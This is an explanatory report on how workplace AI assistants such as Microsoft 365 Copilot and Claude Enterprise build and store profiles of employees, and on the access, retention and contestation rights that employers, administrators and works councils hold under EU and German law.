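# Who Governs the Profiles That Workplace AI Assistants Build of Their Users

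## What is an assistant's profile of its user, and who has a say over it?

A workplace assistant is a general-purpose AI system that an employer provides inside everyday work software. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works within Word, Outlook and Teams, and Anthropic's Claude Enterprise. An employee types a request in ordinary language, and the assistant drafts a letter, summarises a meeting or checks a calculation. The first such assistants started every conversation with no information from earlier ones. Many now have persistent memory: they store information about the user and reuse it in later sessions, so that she doesn't have to explain her job and current projects each time. Some of this information comes directly from the employee. The assistant infers the rest from her chats and behaviour, and its inferences can be wrong.

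Persistent memory reached office software only recently. Microsoft (2025) scheduled a public preview of personalisation from chat history for mid-November 2025, and later set general availability for mid-September 2026. Microsoft's memory is on unless an administrator switches it off, whereas Anthropic's stays off in company accounts until an account owner enables it (*Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*).

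Anna is a hypothetical employee at a German company that gives its staff such an assistant. For some weeks she asks it to check her spreadsheets before she sends them to colleagues, and it stores the entry "needs help with quantitative work" about her.

The entry may well be false, because a careful analyst who knows how easily formulas break might make the same requests for a second look as someone who cannot read a table of percentages. If the entry only leads the assistant to explain formulas at greater length, the harm is a slight irritation. If a manager choosing staff for a forecasting project learns of it, Anna could be passed over. Whether she can find, understand and overturn the entry depends on where it is stored, who controls that storage and which rules bind them.

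### Four kinds of record

The phrase "what the assistant knows about Anna" can refer to four different records. One is the chat log, which contains her messages and the assistant's replies. It shows that she asked the assistant to check spreadsheets, and when.

Saved memory consists of entries that the assistant stores because the user stated them or asked for them. In an example from *A closer look at Work IQ*, by Microsoft's Patton (2026), a user tells Copilot to remember that she dislikes the passive voice, and Copilot stores a note that she prefers the active voice. Patton calls this explicit memory and includes in it the custom instructions that users write.

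Inferred memory consists of entries that the system derived without anyone telling it. Patton calls this implicit memory, which Copilot builds by using chat history to "infer a durable body of insights". In March 2026 Patton announced that Microsoft would add patterns of activity from Teams, Outlook, Word, Excel and PowerPoint in the following months, so Copilot would no longer rely only on what people type to it. Anna's entry is an inferred memory because she asked for checks and never said that she needed help.

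Finally, managers and administrators get usage reports, which count activity. Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard shows how many people in a group used Copilot, how often and in which programs, and estimates from their actions how many working hours Copilot assisted. By default Microsoft withholds figures for groups of fewer than ten employees, and administrators cannot lower that minimum below five. A separate Microsoft report on staff without a paid Copilot licence lists each person's number of prompts and active days, but hides names unless the organisation chooses to show them. Reports like these could show that Anna sent forty prompts last month, but they would not include a remark about her numeracy.

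A memory entry is a separate record from the log, and isolating it can take some work. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the consumer service ChatGPT, using data that participants had obtained through their right under European law to a copy of their personal data. In the exported conversations, ChatGPT called an internal tool named "bio" whenever it stored, updated or deleted something about the user. The study found 2,050 entries by searching for the tool's confirmation message. The entries came from people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

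Vendors' menus do not separate saved memory from inferred memory. According to Microsoft's user guide, Copilot saves key information from conversations without the user asking it to. Anthropic lists everything its assistant has stored under a single heading, "Topics", whether the user dictated it or the system picked it up. Anna's list of saved memories may therefore include a note she never made, and she cannot tell this from the label.

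### The inferred cognitive profile

An inferred cognitive profile is the set of conclusions an assistant draws about how a person thinks, what she knows, what she struggles with and how she prefers to work. Vendors do not use this analytical term. Patton writes of Copilot learning the skills people have and how often they collaborate, and Anthropic's list of what Claude remembers includes "communication preferences and working style". The vendors' wording is milder, but a note on someone's working style is the same kind of record as a note on her numeracy.

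The profile includes conclusions that the system can derive as well as those it has already stored. This broad definition has a practical basis. Patton describes implicit memory as "query-dependent", which suggests that what Copilot draws on varies with the request. Deleted inferences can also return. Switching off personalisation from chat history deletes Copilot's inferences about a user, but switching it back on within 30 days restores them. The material for the profile remains as long as the chats do.

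### The parties and what they want

Anna wants an assistant that helps her without informing on her. IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, published an interview about digital assistance systems in which the speaker says employees' greatest fear about a "robot colleague" is monitoring. The speaker wants works councils to rule out any monitoring of performance and behaviour from the start. A union has its own reasons to stress this fear, but the fear is highly relevant to an assistant's memory, because the record that improves the assistant's help would also interest a supervisor.

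The employer also has legitimate interests. It pays for the tool and wants good answers, and an assistant tends to give better ones when it has the context of someone's work. The employer must also keep company data secure, and Microsoft promises organisations that Copilot respects their access permissions, applies their retention policies to prompts and responses, and supports audits. If someone sues the company or a regulator investigates it, it must search its files and hand over whatever is relevant. Lawyers call this discovery, or eDiscovery when the files are electronic, and Microsoft's eDiscovery tools let administrators search saved and inferred memories. The same search can help Anna, because an employer would struggle to answer a demand for her own data without a way to search the memories, and Microsoft directs administrators to its eDiscovery tools for such requests.

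Vendors compete on personalisation. Patton presents Copilot's knowledge of an organisation's relationships and work patterns as its advantage over rivals that rely on connectors to outside data.

A works council is a body that the employees of a workplace elect, with legal rights against the employer. It differs from a trade union, which workers join and which usually bargains for many workplaces at once. Germany's Works Constitution Act requires the council and the employer to protect the free development of employees' personalities. It also treats an outside expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The law firm Luther, arguing the employers' side, complains that some councils obstruct software on principle and use their rights for the sake of using them.

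The data protection authority and the courts also have a say from outside the workplace. Each EU member state sets up its own authority as an independent public body, and Anna can complain to it. Neither the authority nor the courts are likely to decide everyday questions, such as who may look at a memory entry. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) argues that no technical mechanism settles who has custody of the records of employees' judgment that such systems accumulate, so contracts, procurement terms, workplace policies and collective procedures have to specify what the software then implements.

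### The legal vocabulary

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the handling of information about people. *General provisions*, the edition of its opening chapter from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information does not have to be true or to come from the person it describes. Anna's entry is personal data as soon as the system ties it to her account.

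The GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For its Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic names the customer organisation as controller and itself as processor. Microsoft is also the processor for Copilot, except for the web searches Copilot sends to Bing, for which it is an independent controller. Anna must therefore take her demands to her employer, even though the vendor designed the memory and decided what the settings page shows. Microsoft gives administrators no way to restrict what kind of information Copilot adds to memory, so the employer is legally responsible for content it cannot filter in advance.

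Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person. Article 4(4) of the GDPR gives examples of what may be evaluated, including performance at work, personal preferences, reliability and behaviour. The note "Needs help with quantitative work" fits this definition because it is a judgment of Anna's ability made automatically from her chats, whereas a date format she told the assistant to use does not evaluate her. The definition covers the analysis of preferences as well as performance, and it applies whether or not a manager ever reads the result. A vendor would therefore have a weak case for arguing that the assistant only aims to give better answers and that nobody is appraising her. Profiling is lawful if it meets the GDPR's conditions.

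Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, either instead of or alongside a human manager. An assistant that helps Anna with her spreadsheets is not doing this, but it comes close once her manager uses its entries about her to assign work. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls for transparency and human oversight in algorithmic management.

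Employees' representatives may have a right to information, consultation or co-determination. The European Union (2015), in the consolidated text of its 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees, defines information as the employer giving representatives data so that they can examine a subject, and consultation as an exchange of views and a dialogue. An employer that has consulted properly may then do what it planned. Co-determination is much stronger. The Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide to German law for businesses, explains that under co-determination the employer can act only if the works council agrees, and that an arbitration board decides if the two sides cannot agree.

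Both kinds of right can apply to the same assistant. Section 90 of the Works Constitution Act obliges a German employer to inform the works council of planned working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and to consult it early enough for its objections to affect the plans. Section 87(1) no. 6 requires co-determination when an employer wants to introduce or use "technical devices designed to monitor" how its staff behave or perform. The law firm Covington (2026) advises employers to take account of the council's information and co-determination rights in AI projects generally, but insists on a case-by-case analysis. One of the main disputes in German practice is how far the monitoring clause applies to an assistant's memory.

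If the employer and works council cannot agree on a matter subject to co-determination, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides choose an independent chair together. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The chair votes only in a second round, which is held if the first vote is tied. Either side can challenge the decision in the labour court for exceeding the committee's powers, but only within two weeks. The works council can therefore block a memory feature only until the terms are settled, either by agreement with the employer or by the committee, and those terms may not be the ones it wanted.

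The usual outcome is a works agreement, a binding written contract between the employer and its works council. It applies directly to every employee it covers, and Anna could not sign away her rights under it without the council's consent. Either side can normally end it with three months' notice. But the agreement's rules on matters that the conciliation committee could decide continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them, so an employer could not end a rule on monitoring just by giving notice.

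A collective agreement, or union contract, is a contract between a trade union and an employer or employers' association. Unions may strike for one, but the Works Constitution Act forbids industrial action between a works council and an employer. Collective agreements also take precedence over works agreements. A works agreement cannot cover pay or other conditions that collective agreements fix or normally fix, unless the collective agreement expressly allows it. Co-determination under section 87 does not apply where a collective agreement already regulates the matter.

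### Testing whether Anna can contest the entry

A formal right to challenge a record can be of little use in practice. Inspection means that a person can see what a system holds about them and how it derived that information. Contestation means that they can correct the record, delete it or make others disregard it. For Anna, the four tests are whether she can find the entry, see where it came from, correct or delete it, and stop its use against her.

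A settings page helps a user find an entry in her profile only if she knows the page exists and it lists what the system inferred as well as what she told it. She may also need to find copies stored elsewhere, such as in a file that an administrator exported for a lawsuit.

Anna needs to see the source because she disputes an inference. With only the five words, she can say that they are wrong, but if she can see that they are based on a dozen requests to check formulas, she can explain why those requests do not support the conclusion. Claude links to earlier conversations when it refers to them in an answer. This is the right kind of link, but Anthropic describes it for answers, not for stored entries.

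A correction has to last, so deleting an entry is not enough if the system regenerates it from old chats. Section 83 of Germany's Works Constitution Act offers an older model for comparison. It entitles an employee to read her personnel file, bring a member of the works council along, and add her own comments. This right of reply on its own leaves a mistaken entry in place next to her comment.

Even a lasting deletion comes too late if a manager has already read the entry or copied it into an appraisal. To stop its use against her, Anna needs a rule that binds the employer, such as a ban on managers consulting the memories or on basing any staff decision on them. She also needs a way to invoke the rule without revealing the entry, since asking her manager to delete "needs help with quantitative work" would show it to him.

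## How does an assistant build the profile, and how accurate is it?

Anna needs to know how the assistant produced the entry about her numeracy before she can dispute it. Workplace assistants generally build memory in four steps. Software collects the user's chats and, in some products, emails and documents. A large language model, the type of AI that reads and writes text, condenses this material into short statements about the user. The system stores the statements. When the user makes a new request, the system adds some of them to the text the model receives, without changing the model itself.

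Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Memory* (2025) describes a small test of how Copilot stores and uses preferences. The tester stored a few preferences, including one for a particular set of scripting tools, and then asked for a script that lists user accounts. Copilot used the preferred tools although the request didn't name them. It had also merged some of the tester's instructions to make them shorter, and had taken his job title and location from the company's user directory. Even when a user dictates a preference, then, the system may store it in its own wording.

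### Copilot's memory, layer by layer

Custom instructions require the least inference because the user writes them herself in the settings. Saved memories come from her chats. Bothra (2025), a programme manager at Microsoft, writes in *Unlock the power of personalization* that Copilot saves a memory only when the user clearly intends it to. In Bothra's examples, Copilot will store "I prefer Python for all data science tasks", which is a lasting preference, but not a request to write Python code for one particular analysis. Under this rule, Anna's requests would not have produced a saved memory, because she only ever asked for checks on particular spreadsheets.

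Microsoft's later guidance is looser. In one user guide, Copilot asks permission to save information that seems worth saving, while in another, from February 2026, it saves key information automatically. Copilot also merges related memories and updates those it treats as outdated.

Inference from chat history draws on the requests that Bothra's rule leaves out. Microsoft's guide to managing memory lists the user's job role, common tasks and "skills you want to improve" among the details Copilot infers from chats. An entry like Anna's, "Needs help with quantitative work", fits the last of these, though it is blunter. The inferred details change over time, and Copilot may discard old ones. But according to Microsoft, a saved memory stays until the user deletes it, even if she has deleted the chat it came from.

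Communication memory draws on more than what employees type to Copilot. A language model summarises their emails, chats and meeting transcripts into what Microsoft calls key highlights, which Copilot uses in its answers. itelio's *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, warns that the summaries may occasionally be inaccurate. Each summary links to its sources, as Anna would want her own entry to do. But she can delete a summary only by deleting the email or message behind it, even if she wants to keep that email or message.

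Microsoft first announced this as a new feature. After customers responded, it reissued the notice in August 2025, describing the feature as an extension of existing memory that requires new processing of users' data. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Explains the Differences Between Copilot Memories* (2025) describes the confusion between the two kinds of memory, which the site itself had mixed up a few weeks earlier.

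Microsoft first used communication memory for questions about people. The summaries are private to the user whose mailbox holds them, so Anna's colleagues cannot see hers. But if her manager has a Copilot licence, his memory may contain summaries of emails about her that she cannot see.

The newest layer is Work Insights. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) lists its sources as Teams chats, Outlook emails, transcripts, usage data, profile information such as the user's role, and data from connected systems outside Microsoft 365. Microsoft says it uses this material only to personalise Copilot for that user and does not share it with others. Users can see the result by asking Copilot "What do you know about me", and can then tell it to forget a detail. The reply only summarises the important information, so a detail missing from it may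 still be stored.

Copilot now also learns from how people create and edit content in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, according to Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over*. The paper's examples are harmless preferences for a highlight colour, a date format and executive summaries at the top. In December 2026 Microsoft is extending memory worldwide to Workspaces, the shared areas where teams and Copilot work on a project. Microsoft (2026) shows Copilot listing saved preferences, key decisions and recorded tasks in a Workspace.

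| Layer | Made from | Rollout | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | Text the user writes in settings | July 2025 | Applies once she writes it |
| Saved memories | Statements in Copilot chats | July 2025 | On |
| Details from chat history | Past Copilot chats | Preview from November 2025; general release in March 2026 or from September 2026 | On |
| Communication memory | Emails, chats, meeting transcripts | September 2025 to the end of December 2026 | On, for staff with a Copilot licence |
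| Work Insights | Emails, chats, transcripts, usage and profile data | Reached users by late October 2026 | On, for staff with a Copilot licence |

Microsoft gives conflicting dates for adding chat history. *The End of Starting Over* dates the addition to March 2026, about six months before the general release scheduled in Microsoft's notice to administrators. Microsoft also delayed personalisation from work data from July to November on its product roadmap (Microsoft, 2026), although Topedia Blog was already describing Work Insights in October. A works council that asks when processing began may therefore need the date for its own company, which Microsoft's announcements do not give.

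A single administrative setting, Enhanced Personalization, controls all these layers. An administrator can switch it off for everyone or for a chosen group of employees but, according to Topedia Blog, cannot switch off just one layer. An employer that wants custom instructions but not inference from private messages has to accept or give up both, unless each employee changes their own settings.

### Work IQ and what Copilot can work out afresh

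Memory is one part of Work IQ, Microsoft's software layer that supplies Copilot with information about a company and its staff. Microsoft distinguishes memory, which covers how a person works and communicates, from context, which covers a task's current goals, relevant documents and the people involved. According to Patton, Work IQ helps Copilot learn people's skills, important projects, how often colleagues collaborate, who works with and for whom, and the "velocity of communication". This information comes from the company's own data, including records of who contacts whom and when.

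A system can take some of these directly from records, such as the number of messages between Anna and a colleague, or her reporting line, which is usually in the company directory. Others require judgment. Frequent messages may mean a close partnership or a long quarrel, and slow replies may mean that Anna is disorganised or that she is concentrating. Microsoft publishes no error rates for these inferences.

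Copilot also doesn't need a stored sentence to say something about a person. In a test described in a Topedia post, a user with personalisation switched off asked Copilot what it knew about him from his work content. Copilot ignored its saved memory and still answered from his work data. Someone who can open Anna's spreadsheets and emails could likewise ask an assistant how good she is with numbers, and the assistant could form an opinion on the spot, even if her memory entry had been deleted.

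Employees may not notice when such a layer arrives. Microsoft's account of using Work IQ among its own staff describes no enablement event, no playbook for administrators and no change to how the programs look. Its managers saw measures of answer quality and user satisfaction rise while they added no new content. One said the system "remembers things that the user doesn't even remember themselves" about past work.

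According to Microsoft's *What's new in Work IQ at Ignite 2026* (2026), the memory also carries over between sessions and products, and custom agents (programs that companies build to carry out tasks with a language model) use it too. A mistaken note could therefore affect tools that Anna has never used.

### Skills profiles

Microsoft's separate People Skills system comes closest to recording what an employee can do. It lists a person's skills on her profile card, where colleagues may see them. Microsoft began the rollout in May 2025 with a library of more than 16,000 skills. Skill inference is on by default for staff with an eligible licence. Topedia Blog's *AI skill inferencing in People Skills expands to Microsoft 365 E3/E5 users* (2026) reports its extension to cheaper licences. Organisations must opt in for those licences.

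The system reads job titles, top contacts, and key phrases from emails, meetings and documents. A language model then picks the closest matches in the skills library. In Microsoft's example, an employee creates a document about front-end development, which means building the visible part of a website. The system might tag that person with front-end development, web development, or the programming tools React or Angular. Because the system infers skills from the topics of a person's work, it could also list React or Angular as a skill for a project manager or recruiter who wrote such a document but can't use either tool.

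Microsoft concedes part of this, saying that results may be weaker for soft skills, because activity about a skill may not show that someone applies it, and for frontline staff who spend little time in Microsoft 365. Where a job title is missing, the system infers one from the person's contacts and documents, which reduces accuracy. It ignores data from other business applications and activity more than 90 days old, and normally refreshes its results every 30 days. An analyst who does her modelling in a specialised statistics program could therefore seem to have fewer quantitative skills than a colleague who writes emails about the results. Someone returning from four months of parental leave would have no recent activity to analyse.

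Microsoft's *AI transparency in People Skills* says the goal is to be "accurate in aggregate". That may be enough for a company that wants to know roughly how many of its staff know a programming language, since mistakes about individuals can cancel out, but it doesn't assure Anna that her own profile is accurate. The same document says that People Skills is not designed for performance management or for decisions on promotion and pay, but leaves administrators to decide how the organisation uses the data.

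People Skills records abilities and does not write notes such as "weak at statistics", but a missing skill can still count against someone. Microsoft's *Copilot that understands your organization*, from November 2026, suggests that a product leader planning an AI project ask which team members have the deepest data science skills and where the gaps are. Anna could appear to lack those skills because she does her calculations somewhere the system cannot read.

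This system has better safeguards on what it infers than Copilot's memory does. Microsoft blocks the inference of potentially sensitive skills, and administrators can add others to the list, which they can't do for memory. The profile card marks inferred skills differently from those the employee has confirmed. If an employee rejects a skill, the system records the rejection so that it doesn't suggest the skill again. Anna wants this kind of lasting correction for her memory entry.

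### Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Other vendors use a similar pipeline with less built-in access to the employee's work data. Anthropic added memory to Claude's Team and Enterprise plans in September 2025. Claude summarized a user's chats and kept a separate memory for each project so that details of one client's work would not appear in another's. This separation limits errors as well as leaks, because Claude does not automatically treat a habit from one project as true of the user in general.

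ChatGPT has one setting for saved memories and another, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025, for referring to past chats. Users could read their saved memories as a list, but in 2025 the list did not include what ChatGPT drew from their other chats. In February 2025, Google let its Gemini assistant recall earlier conversations, first for individual subscribers, and said that business customers would get the feature later.

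Vendors' access to work data is becoming more similar. Microsoft now offers a Work IQ plugin that lets the business versions of ChatGPT use Outlook emails, Teams conversations and SharePoint files. An employer that chooses a rival assistant may still be giving it the material Copilot uses to build its profiles.

### What a model can infer from text

Vendors' documentation covers what their products store, while researchers have studied how much a language model could infer about a person when told to. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2023) collected the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked models to guess attributes such as location, age, occupation and income. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got about 85% right with its first guess. In one example, a commuter who never names their city complains of waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre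 typical of Melbourne.

The result showed that people reveal more than they state. But the researchers had no official records of these users. Human readers labelled the attributes from the comments, and the test used labels they were reasonably sure of. The 85% therefore measures how often a model matched an attentive human reader where the text contained a clue. It also concerns facts with a right answer, such as where someone lives, whereas whether someone "needs help with quantitative work" depends on the task, the standard and the day.

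Models do much worse on personality. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used 555 semi-structured interviews with people who had also completed a short personality questionnaire. Three models estimated each person's traits from the transcript. The strongest correlation between the estimates and people's own scores was 0.27, so the estimates accounted for at most about 7% of the differences between people. Peters and Matz (2024) found an average correlation of 0.29 when models read people's Facebook posts.

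The models in the interview study also gave nearly the same estimates when the researchers ran them again. In Anna's case, a manager might ask an assistant twice, get the same answer and take it as confirmation, even though a model can repeat the same mistake. The questionnaires used to check the models are imperfect too, because people don't always describe themselves accurately, but that doesn't give an employer more reason to trust the model. Office chats are probably harder to build a profile from than interviews, because people asking for a shorter email say little about themselves.

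Knowledge gaps are easier to estimate where there are right answers. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) used language models to follow pupils' knowledge through conversations with a tutor, and their method was better than earlier techniques at predicting whether a pupil would answer correctly. Each new answer tested the prediction. Anna's chats provide no such test, because when she has the assistant check a spreadsheet, the exchange doesn't show whether she could have found the error herself.

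Software can also analyze chats for emotional signals. In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers over millions of ChatGPT conversations to find signs of emotional engagement. They studied patterns across many users, so we know from their work that a vendor can scan chats for emotional cues at scale, but not how often it would misjudge one person. Employers would obviously be interested in such cues, though EU law bans some forms of emotion recognition at work.

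### How memories go wrong

There is less evidence about the entries assistants store than about what a model could infer on request. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, the study described earlier, examined the ChatGPT memories of 80 users. The system had created 96% of the entries without the user asking, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. The researchers judged 84% to be directly grounded in what the user had written, which is fairly good for a summariser but leaves about one entry in six without direct support.

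A profile entry can be grounded in a user's chats and still be false about the person. Anna did ask for help with spreadsheets, so a check of her entry against the log would find nothing invented. The assistant's mistake was to infer a lasting trait from a handful of requests, and a study that compares entries with conversations will tend to miss it. Only Anna, or someone who knows her work, could point it out.

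Memory systems also handle change badly. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests assistants with 500 questions about long chat histories, including some about facts that the user later corrected and some that the history cannot answer. Commercial assistants and models that could read long texts lost about 30% in accuracy when they had to retain information across many sessions. Newer models do better on many tasks, but it is still difficult to know when a statement is out of date, because users rarely say so. Someone who asked basic questions about pivot tables in her first month may never tell the assistant that she has since mastered them.

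The benchmark *HaluMem* (2025) tested memory systems separately on extracting statements, updating them and answering questions from them. Mistakes accumulated during extraction and updating and then carried over into the answers. Office 365 IT Pros warns that advice based on Copilot's communication memory may likewise be wrong if the information in a company's files is obsolete or incorrect. Source links help only if users follow them, and the site doubts that many check every citation.

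Some mistakes come from losing track of who is speaking. Suppose Anna asks for help with a leaving speech that her boss will give, in which he jokes that he never learned to add up. The log then contains that joke in the first person, under Anna's account. If the extraction step misses the joke or the change of speaker, it could record that Anna is bad at arithmetic. Role-play, letters drafted for colleagues and questions asked on behalf of a customer create the same risk.

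An assistant can also use an accurate memory where it doesn't belong. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume. The image included a sign for Half Moon Bay, the California town near his home, though nothing in his request called for it. At work, an assistant might similarly mention Anna's difficulties with statistics in a document she is preparing for her whole team.

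An entry can create evidence that seems to support it. If Copilot explains every formula to Anna because of the note about her numeracy, her chat history will fill up with explanations of formulas. When Copilot later reviews that history, it could take them as a sign that she needed them.

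## Who can open, keep or delete the profile?

Copilot keeps the entry "needs help with quantitative work" in Anna's mailbox, in a folder she cannot see. According to Microsoft, this folder holds her saved memories, her custom instructions and the details Copilot inferred from her chats, under the same security policies as her email. The mailbox is part of her employer's tenant, the employer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud, so the employer's administrators can search it.

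### Access to Copilot's memory

*Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who posts as davidrobbins, describes how an administrator can search for a user's Copilot memories. Copilot saves each memory as a contact card in a subfolder named CopilotMemory. The administrator opens Purview, Microsoft's console for legal and compliance searches, selects Anna's mailbox and asks for all contacts. The results include both her memories and her ordinary contacts, which the administrator tells apart by folder name. To delete the memories, the administrator needs a second tool, Graph Explorer, which sends commands directly to Microsoft's cloud.

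| | See | Change | Export | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Saved memories in the settings; a summary of the rest if she asks Copilot | Tells Copilot what to remember; writes custom instructions | Custom instructions and communication memory | Saved memories directly; inferences by deleting the chats behind them or switching chat history off |
| Administrator | Saved and inferred memories; chats, including temporary ones | Switches all personalisation on or off; cannot filter what Copilot stores | Saved and inferred memories | Saved and inferred memories |
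| Manager | No entries, unless an administrator passes them on | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Vendor | Its software processes everything; its engineers may need the employer's approval to look | Its software merges, updates and discards entries | Supplies the tools | Removes inferences 30 days after a switch-off |

The engineers get approval through Customer Lockbox, a Microsoft service that requires support staff to ask the customer before opening its content. These searches don't give the administrator access to Anna's custom instructions, but she can export them herself. She can also download her communication memory, the summaries of her emails and meetings, through her profile card, as itelio explains.

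Her manager can't do any of this directly and would have to go through someone with search rights. In a firm of thirty people, that may be the manager himself. Only the company's own rules can determine whether a pending promotion justifies a search, because Purview's permissions control only who can run one.

People can also come across an entry without looking for it. Lawyers who search a mailbox for correspondence with a supplier also get Copilot prompts and answers unless they filter them out. The filter that davidrobbins recommends removes prompts and answers by item type, but it would leave in memories, which have the item type of contacts. Another option adds the rest of a Copilot conversation from the twelve hours before and after each hit. With that option on, if Anna mentioned the supplier while checking a spreadsheet, the lawyers would also receive her questions about the formulas.

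Afterwards she would have trouble proving what happened to the entry. The audit log, which administrators use to reconstruct events, does not record memory and personalisation actions. For ordinary chats it records the time, the user and the program, though not the text. If Copilot added the note in March, reworded it in April and dropped it in June, the log would show none of this. Microsoft's statement concerns actions on memory, so a works council should ask separately whether Purview logs administrators' searches, since those records would show who had read Anna's entries.

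A temporary chat keeps Copilot from drawing conclusions about Anna, but it does not keep the conversation confidential from her employer. Copilot neither reads nor updates memory during the chat, and the conversation does not appear in her history. Microsoft warns, however, that her employer may retain the conversation, which she can no longer open, and that IT administrators may be able to read it. Temporary chats appear in Purview just as normal ones do.

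How Anna can delete an entry herself depends on what kind it is. She can remove a saved memory in the settings, but switching the feature off leaves it in storage. Switching chat history off deletes inferred details, according to Microsoft, but only after 30 days. Switching it back on within 30 days of the deletion restores them, so a note could return almost two months after she rejected it. Deleting every chat where the information appeared removes it within seven days, but Anna would have to guess which chats led Copilot to infer that her numeracy might be weak. Microsoft also suggests contacting the IT administrator, which means telling a colleague what the note says.

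If a company switches personalisation off for everyone, the details Copilot has inferred about users disappear after 30 days. Saved memories stay in the mailboxes, where Copilot no longer uses them but administrators can still find them. A works council that gets personalisation switched off therefore also needs to ask the employer to delete the saved memories.

### Deleted entries can stay on file

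Until the autumn of 2026, a memory that Anna deleted was gone for her employer too. Companies use retention policies to keep data for a fixed period or delete it after one, but according to Microsoft's guidance of May 2026, these policies did not apply to memory. A company that deleted chats after three months could not do the same with the memories Copilot had made from them.

In August, Microsoft (2026) listed a retention control for memory as in development, with release planned for September. The control has since been released, but sources differ on when. *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* (Asböck, 2026) described it as available on 4 October. *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* (Redmond, 2026) dated the new arrangement, with separate policies for chats and memories, to late October. Microsoft often releases features to customers in stages,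 which may explain the different dates.

When Anna edits or deletes a memory, the earlier wording moves to a folder in her mailbox that she cannot see, and stays there for as long as her employer's policy requires. Copilot stops using it, but compliance staff can still search for it. Asböck, a systems engineer, mentions internal reviews as well as legal requests as reasons to do so.

Deleting the note may even draw attention to it. Someone comparing versions could see that she had removed a remark about her numeracy, and might take this as a sign that it was true. But the old versions can also help her, because without log entries they are the best history of the memory. If her manager had copied the note into an appraisal and Copilot had since dropped it, a preserved version could prove that the judgment came from the software. Whether the copies help or harm her will depend largely on the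 employer's rules about who may open the folder and for what purpose.

The new policies do not make active memories expire, so an employer that wants every entry gone after six months would still have to remove them itself. It is also unclear how the policies treat details that Copilot revises without being asked. Asböck describes copies of items that a user edits or deletes, while Microsoft's roadmap refers more broadly to changes in memory and includes details inferred from chats. Microsoft says that traces of an inference disappear within seven days after a user deletes the chats. If the broader description is right, that assurance applies only to what Copilot actively uses.

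An undated Microsoft FAQ calls memory a preview and says administrators cannot enforce retention rules for it. A works council that relied on that answer would get the retention rules wrong, so anyone negotiating over the feature should check how current Microsoft's documentation is.

Retention policies have covered the chats behind the memories for longer than the memories themselves. In Microsoft's example, a policy keeps prompts for 30 days and then deletes them. If a user deletes a prompt after ten days, it disappears from Copilot but stays searchable until the 30 days are up, and typically for another two to eight days while the system clears it. Even a policy of deleting everything after one day can take 16 days to complete.

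### Claude's smart reports

Claude's company plans put one person, the Primary Owner, in charge of the organisation's account. According to Anthropic, the Primary Owner can request data exports that may contain an employee's conversations, uploaded files and usage patterns. Reading hundreds of exported chats takes a person a long time, but smart reports have Claude read them instead.

Anthropic made smart reports generally available on its Claude Enterprise plan on 28 October 2026, after a beta in September. According to its guide, *Get started with smart reports*, an owner, an administrator or someone with a suitable role chooses a team, a period of up to the last 28 days and the products to include, and can add questions. Claude then reads a sample of the team's transcripts, groups the sessions by type of work and output, and shows their cost. Readers can click on a type of work to see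 its sessions, ranked by cost, each with a one-paragraph summary and a date. The report also lists what got in people's way, such as missing connections to other software or repeated rework.

These reports contain new conclusions based on the transcripts, not on Claude's stored memory, so Anna could delete every memory entry without changing what a report contains about her work. If she has asked Claude to check the same spreadsheet five times, it might summarise the session as repeated rework.

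Anthropic leaves the feature off by default and limits each organisation to ten reports a month. Reports hide employees' names unless the organisation allows them. If Claude identifies a conversation as personal, the report includes it only in totals, with no summary, individual session or name. Anthropic also warns customers that the reports "aren't designed and should not be used" to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

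The limits vary in strength. The product enforces the default setting and the monthly quota. It also excludes personal conversations, but this depends on Claude recognising them. The warning about evaluation is only an instruction to the customer, and Anthropic has no obvious way of knowing why a team lead opened a report. According to Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026), owners can let team leads who aren't administrators run reports on their own groups, so that those closest to the work can act on the findings. Those team leads often write the appraisals as well.

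Hiding names helps less in a small team. If only Anna prepares forecasts, a summary of a forecasting session on 12 October identifies her to everyone in the department. A team lead planning training could reasonably use a custom question to ask which tasks people need most help with, and get an answer that points to one person. The consultancy Slalom, an Anthropic customer, says in the launch announcement that the reports help it decide where to focus learning. At Wix, by contrast, a software engineer says that each report draws on tens of thousands of sessions. A single employee would be hard to pick out of those totals.

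The Austrian trade union federation ÖGB, which represents about 1.2 million workers, objected on 6 November. In ÖGB's *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), its digitalisation expert Sebastian Klocker warns that employers could use the reports to see which uses of Claude count as inefficient or private, and that certain settings let them attribute results to individuals. Klocker argues that when a company says a system isn't meant for monitoring individuals, that is a reason to examine it closely. ÖGB demands a ban on using AI to permanently monitor performance and behaviour. It also demands that employers involve works councils before introducing a system and tell employees which data they analyse and why.

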